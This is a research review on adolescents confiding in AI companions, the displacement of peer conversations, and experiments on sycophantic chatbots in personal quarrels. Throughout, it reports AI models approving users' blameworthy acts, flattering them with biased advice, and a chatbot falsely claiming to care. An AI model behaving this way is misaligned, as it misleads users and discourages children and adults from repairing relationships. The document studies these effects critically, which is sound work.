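Lonely children are more likely to confide in AI. In the March survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or problems with it, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. The gap was similar between children who found it hard to make friends (48%) and those who didn't (31%). Children who often felt lonely were also much more likely to say they would go to a chatbot first (14%) than those who hardly ever felt lonely (3%).

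A single survey can't show which side of the link is the cause, as Common Sense Media cautions. Either way, many of the children most likely to confide in a chatbot have few friends, and the argument is hardest to make for them.

Chatbot use also varies by race, ethnicity and disability. McClain and colleagues found that boys and girls used chatbots in much the same ways, but 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from one, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of white teenagers. They don't explain the difference. Laird and colleagues found that half of high school students with a formal support plan for a disability had back-and-forth conversations with AI at least once a week, compared with 30% of other students. These conversations include ones about schoolwork, so the figures don't show that the students were looking for company.

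### A chatbot that says it cares

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested which adolescents prefer a chatbot that talks like a friend. The study recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, online. Everyone read two short conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the "relational" version, the chatbot tells the student that it cares and will always be there to listen. In the "transparent" version, it explains that AI doesn't have feelings and talks about what usually helps students in this position. Both versions are supportive and encourage the student to speak to the group.

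Among the 253 adolescents who gave a clear preference, 67% chose the relational chatbot, 14% chose the transparent one and 19% thought they were equally good. Another 27 adolescents, nearly a tenth of the sample, didn't want to chat with either. Parents also preferred the relational chatbot over the transparent one for their child, but by a smaller margin, 53% to 29%.

In Kim and colleagues' study, the adolescents found the relational chatbot more human-like, likeable and trustworthy than the transparent one. The clearest difference was in emotional closeness, which they rated at 3.6 out of 5 for the relational chatbot and 2.8 for the transparent one. The relational chatbot also scored about 0.4 points higher on helpfulness, a bigger gap than the one for trust. Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents thought both equally helpful, but the difference in helpfulness was statistically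 insignificant only in a model that adjusted for other factors. It is therefore doubtful that designers could remove the talk of caring with little loss of helpfulness.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were on average more anxious (51 against 45) and more stressed (56 against 52) than those who preferred the transparent one, on scales where ten points is one standard deviation. Their parents also rated the children's family relationships lower, at 47 against 52. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot scored about four points lower on peer relationships than those who liked both equally, but they didn't differ reliably from those who preferred the transparent one. There was no clear difference in depressive symptoms.

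Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, so the comparisons with them are imprecise. The participants also read conversations presented as someone else's, and liking a transcript is very different from relying on a companion. The study doesn't show which came first, although Kim and colleagues cite longitudinal research in which anxiety and depression at age 13 predicted using technology for company and escape, which can increase dependence on AI.

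The two conversations also treat the classmates differently, which matters for moral development. The transparent chatbot says that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally, which gives the student a reason to see the classmates more charitably. The relational chatbot says it hates what happened and doesn't defend the classmates. Some adolescents may have preferred it because it took the student's side, and not only because it sounded warm. Researchers can't separate these two explanations using a single pair of transcripts.

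### What young people actually type

Nearly all of these figures come from young people's own reports. Pew and Common Sense Media's March survey both recruited them through their parents, and a teenager who suspects that a parent might see her answers may play down how much she confides in a chatbot. She would have some reason to, since McClain and colleagues found that only 18% of parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Some parents also don't know that their teenager uses chatbots, since 51% said their teenager did, while 64% of the teenagers said they did.

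Records of real use would avoid this problem. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* partly provides them by analysing what young Americans typed into AI apps and sorting it by topic. But keystrokes capture only the user's side of a conversation. They could show that a girl told a chatbot she had repeated a secret, and even which details she left out, but not whether the chatbot excused her or asked how her friend felt.

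None of the surveys has a separate category for moral questions. "Feelings or personal problems" could mean a quarrel with a friend, a parent's illness or nerves before an exam, and only some of these involve a wrong to put right. One child in the March survey wrote that people their age use AI for "advice on friends or dating or whatever". In Robb and Mann's survey, 11% of teenage users said they had practised apologising or resolving conflicts with a companion and then used those skills in real life, but nobody checked how the apologies went.

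## What the use of AI companions replaces

The argument's fourth premise is that companions replace disagreement with peers or change how young people approach it, so a child who tells a chatbot about a quarrel often won't have the conversation she would otherwise have had. If she still has that conversation, she loses nothing. Researchers call it displacement when one activity takes the place of another. Companions could displace time, occasions or expectations, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

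### Time, occasions and expectations

AI companions can take up time that teenagers would otherwise spend with friends. They can also replace particular conversations, because a young person who has talked something over with a companion may feel no need to raise it with anyone else. Using a companion can also change what young people expect of others, who may come to seem slow, moody or demanding by comparison.

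The 12-year-old who repeated her friend's secret could miss the chance to learn from it even if the companion takes no time away from the friendship. Suppose she talks to a companion for ten minutes at bedtime, when she would otherwise have been lying awake. It reassures her, and she decides to let the matter blow over. A week later the friend gets tired of sitting alone at lunch, and the two girls start spending time together again without mentioning the secret. They spend as many hours together as they would have without the companion, so a diary of the girl's time would show nothing unusual. But her friend never tells her that two people asked about the secret in front of everyone, and the girl never has to work out how to put things right.

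Expectations can change even if the conversation happens. The girl might apologise the next morning and resent that her friend takes until Thursday to forgive her, when the companion took a few seconds. If she concludes that people aren't worth the trouble, she may avoid the next difficult conversation.

Lost occasions to settle quarrels matter most to the argument, because a child gives reasons, hears the other side and reaches a settlement only if someone raises the quarrel. Lost time with other children matters mainly because quarrels come up when children are together, but it is much easier to measure. The girl in the example would be among the 80% of teenage companion users in Robb and Mann's survey who spent more time with friends than with companions, so measuring time could miss the occasion she lost. The survey's question about choosing a companion over a person for a serious conversation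 comes closer to measuring such occasions, though the person might have been a parent.

The loss can also affect children who don't use companions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when users turn their attention from friends and family to a companion, those people lose company and support too. In the example, the friend never receives an apology and gets no practice in deciding whether to accept one.

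### The warning from Ha and colleagues

In a commentary in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, Thao Ha and colleagues divide the problem a little differently. Their term "relational displacement" covers both time and occasions, while "maladaptive relational learning" is mostly about expectations. They suggest that teenagers who avoid difficult conversations may not develop skills that protect against depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that teenagers who expect constant validation may cope worse with rejection and be more vulnerable to dating violence.

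Two of the co-authors are high school students, aged 16 and 17, from a youth advisory board. One of them, Susana Ortega, told Arizona State University that someone who is always fully satisfied has no "learning experience with challenges or obstacles". Other teenagers mentioned asking AI instead of classmates for help with homework. Small requests like this are one way classmates become friends, and children have the most reason to make up with friends after a quarrel.

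In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's podcast episode *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection*, Ha describes young people as "outsourcing" some of what they would learn from relationships. The commentary makes a plausible case that this could happen, and the teenagers' examples suggest that it sometimes does. The commentary doesn't measure how often this happens, or whether the teenagers who do it become worse at handling disagreements.

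### What happened with the internet

Psychologists had a similar argument about the early internet. In 1998 Robert Kraut and his colleagues reported on 169 people in Pittsburgh during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles and feel somewhat lonelier and more depressed. When the team followed up with many of the same people a few years later, most of these effects had faded. In a newer sample, the effects of internet use were generally positive, though outgoing people benefited more than shy ones.

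In 2007 the Dutch researchers Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter compared two explanations of how going online affects teenagers. The displacement hypothesis is that time online replaces time with existing friends and so makes teenagers less happy. The stimulation hypothesis is that talking online brings existing friends closer. Their survey of about 1,200 Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds supported the stimulation hypothesis. Those who used instant messaging more tended to spend more time with their friends and have better friendships, which was associated with greater well-being. Chatting in public chatrooms, often with strangers, had no such benefit.

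Worries about a new technology can therefore be reasonable at first and out of date a few years later. But the Dutch result depended on teenagers messaging their friends, who could take offence or refuse to reply. An AI companion can bring friends closer only indirectly, for example by persuading the girl to apologise. Kraut, who also co-wrote *Living with AI Companions*, now has evidence that again fits displacement, though it comes from adults.

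### What the evening would otherwise have held

To know what a companion replaces, researchers need to know what the child would have done without it (the counterfactual). A girl who tells a companion about something she regrets might otherwise have called her friend, told her mother, watched videos until midnight or lain awake feeling guilty.

When a girl who feels guilty turns to an AI companion, what she loses depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have rung her friend or told her mother, she loses a conversation that Piaget or Hoffman would have valued. If she would have watched videos, she loses very little, and the companion may do her some good. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026) lists less doomscrolling among the possible benefits of AI for adolescents' mental health, and the replacement of traditional therapy among the possible harms. The case is hardest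 to judge if she would have lain awake. That would have taught her nothing directly, but the guilt might have driven her to apologise in the morning, and a companion that relieves it takes away her reason to.

In Common Sense Media's March survey, 56% of children said they would turn first to an adult and 32% to a friend. If children who confide in AI would otherwise have split between adults and friends in the same proportion, about 64% of the conversations AI replaces would have been with adults and 36% with friends. This is a rough estimate, because children who use AI may differ from the rest and some of the conversations would never have happened with anyone. Even the 36% overstates how often AI replaces dealing with a quarrel directly, because a child who confides in one friend about another still hasn't faced the friend she wronged.

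For some children, an AI companion may not replace anyone. Gill's *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection* cites a British survey in which about a quarter of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had no one else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children. About a quarter of the vulnerable children also said they would rather talk to AI than to a real person, twice the share among other children. The same child could easily give both answers, and a child who comes to prefer chatbots for lack of anyone else might still prefer them after finding people to talk to.

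Teenagers were also seeing less of each other long before companions became popular. The psychologist Jean Twenge and her colleagues estimated from national surveys that American students in their last year of high school spent about an hour less a day socialising in person in 2016 than in the late 1980s. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness reported that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent roughly 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 40 minutes in 2020. The pandemic lowered the 2020 figure, but the decline had begun years earlier. ChatGPT and Character.AI both appeared in late 2022, so companions can't have caused the decline.

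The Nuffield Foundation's *Social thinning in a digital age* suggests that digital technology may be blamed too much for adolescents' troubles, and that the relationships and places that used to support them have dwindled. If so, an hour with an AI companion is less likely to replace an hour with friends today than it would have been in 1990, because adolescents now spend fewer hours with friends. But when friends meet less often, they have fewer chances to settle a quarrel in person, so losing one of those chances matters more.

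Twenge's team also found that, within the same generation, teenagers who used social media more tended to see their friends more. Sociable teenagers do more of both, which can hide displacement in a survey. Surveys of AI companion use may instead overstate displacement, because lonely teenagers have more reason to use companions.

### What teenagers and parents describe

Two analyses of Reddit posts, both from September 2026, provide the most direct accounts from young people. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, searched two forums for teenagers and six for parents, covering January 2023 to July 2026. They used AI models to find posts about young people and AI companions and label what each described, and checked samples by hand. They found 1,489 such posts on the teenage forums and 139 on the parenting forums. Of these, 8.8% on the teenage forums and 9.4%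 on the parenting forums described AI taking the place of real contact.

The rates are almost the same, but the two groups worried about different losses. Teenagers wrote about losing contact with friends, parents and partners. One no longer interacted with real people, and another confided everything to ChatGPT instead of talking to parents and friends. A third felt they were competing with Character.AI for a girlfriend's attention. Parents mostly feared that their children would stop talking to them. One asked why a child would go to a parent who might say no when a companion never would.

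The 9% figure is a share of posts, so it can't be read as the share of teenagers whose friendships suffer. Berkane and colleagues kept any post that named a companion app, even a complaint that the app was down, which lowers the figure, but people with a problem may be more likely to post, which would raise it. The parents' figure rests on 13 posts and could easily have been 5% or 15% by chance. The model's labels for displacement are also uncertain. They agreed only moderately with the human coders' labels (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and only five posts in the sample used for this check described displacement.

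Parents may be poorly placed to notice what AI companions replace. Berkane and colleagues argue that parents notice visible effects, such as late nights, or messages that stand out in a chat log, such as sexual ones. A child venting to a companion about a fight with a friend produces neither. Emotional support and advice came up in 31% of posts on the teenage forums and 19% of posts on the parenting forums. One parent did find a chat in which their daughter had asked what to do when she and her friends fight. Most parents wouldn't know that such a chat existed, let alone whether their child went on to speak to the friends involved.

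Some of the teenagers thought they were sparing their friends by taking their troubles to an AI companion instead. That can be considerate, particularly if a friend is already struggling, but it is less so when the trouble is something the teenager did to that friend.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked specifically for overreliance. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums, kept those with wording that suggested attachment, distress or overuse, and had an AI model judge which ones a 13- to 17-year-old had probably written. They drew 17,053 quotations from these, across 3,930 posts. One writer described using a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another said the chatbot supplied most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations.

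A third writer felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. Here the companion interfered with the pursuit by appearing to have needs. But another user said that practising romantic conversations with an AI had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt, so in that case the companion seems to have led to a conversation instead of replacing one.

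Namvarpour and colleagues selected posts for signs of overreliance, so their results can't show how common any of these experiences are. Teenagers who tried a companion for a week and went back to their friends also have little reason to post about it. The posts do show that some users, probably teenagers, describe changed expectations much as Ha and colleagues feared. But a person who says that a companion replaced their friends is guessing what their social life would have been without it. Surveys that ask users directly have the same weakness, including *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* (Xiao, 2026), which asked 843 users aged 18 to 29 how far companions had displaced their offline social lives.

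### Before and after Replika

Researchers can rely less on users' explanations by following the same people over time. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared what each of 1,984 Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after first posting in a Replika forum. They then compared the changes with those among similar people who posted about general chatbots, voice assistants or neither. They matched people on how much they posted, the words they used and earlier signs of distress.

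After their first Replika post, users' language showed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking than the comparison groups' did. The share of their posts that sounded lonely rose about half a percentage point more than in each comparison group. Users also wrote more about relationships. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that unconditional support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", and that over time "people stop reaching out".

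Using a companion may change what people expect from relationships and so reduce the time they spend with others, but the Reddit data don't measure either effect. The closest measure of reaching out is how often people replied to others' posts relative to starting their own. This fell among Replika users compared with people who posted about chatbots or voice assistants, but not compared with people who posted about neither. The claim therefore depends mainly on interviews with 18 users, all adults. Some of them had also used companions to practise hard conversations, such as one with a supervisor at work, before having them.

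The increase in lonely language has other possible explanations. People often take up a companion after a bereavement or a break-up, and matching on the previous year's posts can't fully account for an event that happened just before they started. Yuan and colleagues also collected each person's entire Reddit activity, which seems to include the Replika forums. Loneliness is a common subject there, and by definition nobody in the study had posted there during the "before" year. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the move to those forums more than a change in how people felt.

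### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people directly. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, as did those who used chatbots more for companionship or told them more about themselves. The links were weak. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to spend about a sixth of a standard deviation less time than average with others.

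People who spent less time with others also reported lower well-being, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that companion use is linked to lower well-being mainly because it displaces this time. But they asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen since the first. A user who moved to a new city, lost touch with friends and then spent her evenings on Character.AI would produce the same pattern as one who neglected her friends to use it.

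The study also lost 63% of its original participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them, and heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but that can't recover what the missing people would have said. The average participant was also about 30 at the start, so the findings may not apply to children, who have had less experience of quarrelling with friends.

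### Which comes first

Lonely people may seek out AI companions, companions may make people lonelier, or both. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tested both directions over a year with more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, and the results depended on the measure. When the measure was a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When it was a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. The broader measure is the better guide to whether people are losing touch with others. The analysis was exploratory.

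The closest evidence on minors links anxiety or depression to later dependence on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a large longitudinal study that found this link. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, which apparently describes the same study, reports that dependence on AI had no effect on anxiety or depression. These findings support the idea that troubled teenagers seek AI out, but they don't rule out displacement, because a teenager could stop talking through quarrels with friends without becoming depressed.

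Companions may make somewhat older students both more comfortable and more avoidant. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly more anxious about social interaction at the next survey, and anxious students tended to become lonelier. But feeling supported was also directly linked to less loneliness later. Both results would fit a girl who talks to a chatbot after a quarrel with a friend, feels better that evening, and is more nervous about the friend the next morning, though the study didn't ask about quarrels.

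No published study seems to have followed minors over time to see whether using companions reduces their contact with friends or how often they raise disagreements. Hopelab's *We still have time* quotes a University of North Carolina team's review, which describes research on adolescents and AI as "in its earliest stages". Less than 15% of the developmental research addresses mental health, and even fewer studies look at companionship or social development. Much of the existing research consists of one-time surveys, like the one Arthur Herbener and Malene Damholdt gave to Danish high school students about chatbots and loneliness. In PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?*, Herbener said the survey could not establish whether chatbot use causes loneliness or the reverse. Randomly assigning people to use a companion would help, although *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion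 Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on relationships in 21 days.

Ha's 18-month study could come closer, because it will follow both members of each couple. If the researchers ask both partners what they have argued about, they could find grievances that one partner told a chatbot but never raised with the other. They would still need to know how many grievances teenagers kept to themselves before they had chatbots.

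## Experiments on agreeable AI, quarrels and friendships

Experiments assign people at random to talk to an agreeable AI or to an alternative, so loneliness can't explain the results as it can in a survey. Two teams with some members in common have run such experiments on quarrels and close relationships. The first team found that an agreeable AI made people more certain they were right and less willing to make up. The second found that it made people slightly less satisfied with their dealings with others. All the participants were adults. The teams also compared agreement with different alternatives, which makes their results hard to combine.

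### How often AI takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models sided with 51% of the blamed posters. When they took a clear position on the potentially harmful acts, they approved 47% of the time.

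The study's best-known figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points, so it is easy to misread. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the underlying counts for the requests for advice. Among answers that took an explicit position, the models approved in about 87% and people in 39%, so the models approved more than twice as often. But these percentages exclude most answers, which took no explicit position. When all answers are counted, people explicitly approved in about 12% and the models in 11% to 40%.

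In a letter to *Science*, which had published the study, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned its comparison of AI with people. Meng objected that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and her co-authors accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They also say that the result held when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead, and that nobody knows how AI would compare with people close to the user. This dispute doesn't affect the experiments, which compare one AI reply with another.

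### Verdicts on imaginary quarrels

In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The Reddit community had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had cleared the poster of wrongdoing. In one, a man tells his relatives that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. In another, a 15-year-old says at her birthday dinner that her mom bought her a phone, then explains in front of her mother that she meant her aunt, "the one who actually raised me". Participants imagined being the poster and read an AI reply that either cleared or blamed them.

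They then rated how far they were in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure their willingness to repair the relationship, they also answered three questions about whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. People who read an approving reply put themselves about two points further in the right and were about 1.3 points less willing to repair the relationship. Whether the reply sounded like a warm friend or a neutral machine made no clear difference to either rating. A second experiment, with 801 people, found somewhat smaller effects of the same kind.

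Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the story. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving reply. These messages are the closest Cheng and colleagues come to measuring conduct, but participants didn't send them. The instructions also asked people to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong", so those who had just read that they were in the wrong could have been repeating that judgement.

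### A real quarrel in eight turns

The third experiment used quarrels from the participants' own lives. The researchers described four situations, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and accepted only people who had been through something very similar to at least one. Another situation, telling a friend's crush that the friend liked him, is similar to what the 12-year-old did. More than half of the 1,713 recruits had no such quarrel to describe, and the final sample was 800 people.

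Each participant discussed the quarrel with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight turns. Hidden instructions told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The instructions also told both to stay polite and empathic, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it. To check whether the agreeable version was realistic, the researchers gave the same conversations to the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both approved of users' actions about as often as the agreeable version did.

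People who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.03 points (about 25%) more in the right and were 0.49 points (about 10%) less willing to repair the relationship. Judging by the published margins of error, these effects are roughly 0.6 and 0.26 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium and small. They are weaker than the effects in the imaginary quarrels. People know much more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read, and these participants had probably formed a view of theirs long before the chat.

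The disapproving version also raised the other person's point of view much more often than the agreeable one, which did so in fewer than 10% of its replies. Hoffman would expect hearing that your friend had to face questions about her secret in front of the class to do more good than hearing "you were wrong". The experiment can't separate their effects, because the disapproving version supplied both.

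Participants preferred the agreeable version: they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Few seem to have noticed that it was taking their side. When they wrote down their impressions, 7% of the agreeable group called the AI objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% in the other group. Flattery from ordinary models can also be hard to notice because, according to Stanford University (2026), they rarely say outright that the user is right and tend to use neutral, academic-sounding language instead.

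Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote a commentary on the study for *Science*, *In defense of social friction* (2026). She told Scientific American that people notice more of these flattering comments the longer they work with a chatbot, "and it makes us feel good" (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

### Telling people that the AI flatters them

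Warning people that a flattering reply comes from an AI may not reduce its influence. In the second experiment on imaginary quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but it influenced them just as much. The reply had a stronger effect on participants who considered its source more objective, whether they thought that source was a person or an AI.

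Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested blunter labels. They had 2,610 adults talk to the same agreeable model for eight turns about a real quarrel. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. A third read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

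The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem slightly less objective, but they had no clear effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The study could have missed small benefits, such as a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's sense of being right from the strongest warning.

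Everyone in this follow-up talked to the agreeable version of the model, so the study can't confirm that agreement caused the original effect. It can be mistaken for a replication because it reuses the model and the measures. No independent team seems to have published a replication of the original comparison.

### Three weeks of advice

Studying a single chat about an old quarrel reveals little about what happens to friendships when someone consults an agreeable AI every other day. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies on this question with 3,075 American adults. Cheng was again a co-author.

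In the first study, 228 people thought about discussing a personal problem. They wanted far more emotional support and recognition of their strengths from someone close to them than from an AI, but about as much practical advice from either. In the second study, another 391 people discussed a problem with an agreeable or a neutral AI. The agreeable AI was better at providing emotional support and recognition, which people mainly want from friends, but no better at providing practical advice.

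In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally talk to about a problem, discussed it with one of the two AIs, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who talked to the agreeable AI expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). Both effects were larger when the person was a friend or relative than in the whole sample, which included romantic partners. The second result gives some support to the idea that companions replace occasions to talk with other people. However, participants made predictions about confidants, not about someone they had quarrelled with, and the study didn't measure whether anyone went on to have the conversation.

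The fourth study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. The researchers randomly assigned them to an agreeable AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Unlike many AI companions, the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

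People with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Those with the agreeable AI were also closer to treating the AI and their friends and family as equally good sources of advice. That shift appeared early and persisted, with little sign that it was still growing.

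Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing others with the AI. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the agreeable group the gap was 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. However, the same people rated both how understood they felt and how satisfied they were, so someone annoyed with her friends that month may rate them low on both.

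The agreeable AI had no clear effect on three of the study's four main outcomes. It did not significantly change how understood people felt by others or their intellectual humility, meaning their readiness to accept that they might be mistaken. Nor did it clearly lead them to rate themselves above the average person. The researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main test, so the finding about it is less secure than the headline makes it sound.

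### The challenging AI and the group without one

The challenging AI questioned people's views and pointed out flaws in their reasoning. People found it less helpful than the agreeable AI, felt less understood by it and felt less good after talking to it. They also came away less certain of their own views and less inclined to follow its advice. Yet over the three weeks, emotional well-being did not differ clearly between people with the agreeable AI and those with either of the others, so being challenged several times a week doesn't seem to have made people unhappy. The agreeable AI's advice was also more self-centred and less considerate of others than that of the other two.

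The paper's main text reports no outcomes for the group without an AI, whose members filled in only the first and last surveys. It therefore doesn't show whether agreeable AI is worse for people than no AI. The gap in satisfaction could mean that the agreeable AI lowered satisfaction, that the neutral AI raised it, or both.

Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial is a partial substitute because it compared a companion with a non-AI activity. As *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises it, 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People who wanted social connection tended to see the companion as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming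 than the companion.

In the last of the five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three AIs without knowing which was which. About 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They didn't find its advice more useful. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objectivity.

### Agreement compared with what?

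The comparison model in the Science study was instructed to disapprove of whatever the user had done, although The Star's *Seeking a sounding board beware the eager to please chatbot* (2026) described it as "more impartial". Some of the difference between the groups may therefore have arisen because the model's responses made people feel guiltier than they otherwise would have.

The reported changes imply that people rated how right they were at about 5.2 out of 7 on average after the agreeable chat and 4.2 after the disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues report no ratings from before the chat and had no group that skipped it, so it is unclear how much of this difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval. Each would account for half if people would have answered 4.7 without any chat, but disapproval would account for all of it if they would have answered 5.2.

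They left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If neutral replies already reassure people, the other team's comparison of neutral and agreeable replies will make agreement look less harmful than it is.

In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim's team did compare an agreeable AI with a neutral one in quarrels. A single conversation with the agreeable AI did not make people blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less. If the researchers split the sample evenly, the study was very likely to detect an effect as large as the one on repair in the Science study. The result counts against the idea that agreement affects repair mainly by making people forget the other side. But the study did not measure willingness to apologise, and a girl can understand why her friend is hurt, not blame her, and still decide not to apologise.

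Of these studies, only *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a full comparison with no AI. In the experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how much money to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with a more sycophantic one, or decided without a chat. The ordinary AI flattered people and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported their leaning. Chatting with it still moved people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it also raised points they hadn't considered. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite.

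The more sycophantic AI did less than the ordinary one to make people's choices converge, so agreement had an effect. But it didn't push people further in the direction they were leaning than having no chat did. People also enjoyed it less and found it less useful than the ordinary AI. This can fit with the preference for agreement in the other studies if people like about as much agreement as current models already provide.

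These decisions were mostly about money, forecasts and policy, and none involved anyone the participant had hurt. Someone deciding how to invest has less reason to want to hear that she is a good person than someone who has hurt another person.

| Study | Agreeable AI compared with | Outcome | Effect of agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, real quarrels | Disapproving AI | Feeling in the right | 1.03 points higher out of 7 |
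| Cheng and colleagues, real quarrels | Disapproving AI | Willingness to repair | 0.49 points lower out of 7 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Neutral AI | Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.19 points lower out of 7 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, further study | Neutral AI | Blame and perspective-taking | No increase in blame or loss of perspective-taking |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary AI | No AI | Gap between people leaning opposite ways | 0.22 standard deviations smaller |
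| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic AI | No AI | Gap between people leaning opposite ways | No clear difference |

Agreement by itself probably makes people somewhat less willing to repair a quarrel, but by less than the half a point in the Science study, and perhaps by much less. The relevant comparison depends on what the 12-year-old would have done that evening without the AI. If she would have faced her friend, the disapproving AI is the better stand-in, because the friend would have told her that she was in the wrong. If she would have lain awake, the agreeable AI should be compared with no AI, and nobody has reported that comparison for quarrels. A developer choosing how a companion should respond would want to compare an agreeable companion with a neutral one.

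Greater willingness to apologise isn't always an improvement. The researchers chose quarrels in which reasonable people could take either side, and the disapproving AI blamed everyone, so some of the people it persuaded may have had nothing to apologise for. A child whose friend bullies her could be worse off with a companion that always finds fault with her than with one that always agrees.

### From adults to adolescents

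Participants in the Science study were 38 years old on average, and most participants in the warning-label study were between 25 and 44. The narrator of one imaginary dilemma, the story about the phone, was a teenage girl, but the participants who imagined being her were adults.

Adolescents could be more easily swayed by flattering replies than adults, who have years of experience with apologies, because they are still learning how apologies work. Thao Ha, who led the commentary on teenagers and AI, told Arizona State University that small moments of connection in the teenage years are "little building blocks" for later relationships. Common Sense Media's survey found that younger teenagers trust companions more than older teenagers do. In the imaginary quarrels, approving replies had a stronger effect on adults with a more positive attitude to AI, but this pattern was not clear when people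 discussed their own quarrels.

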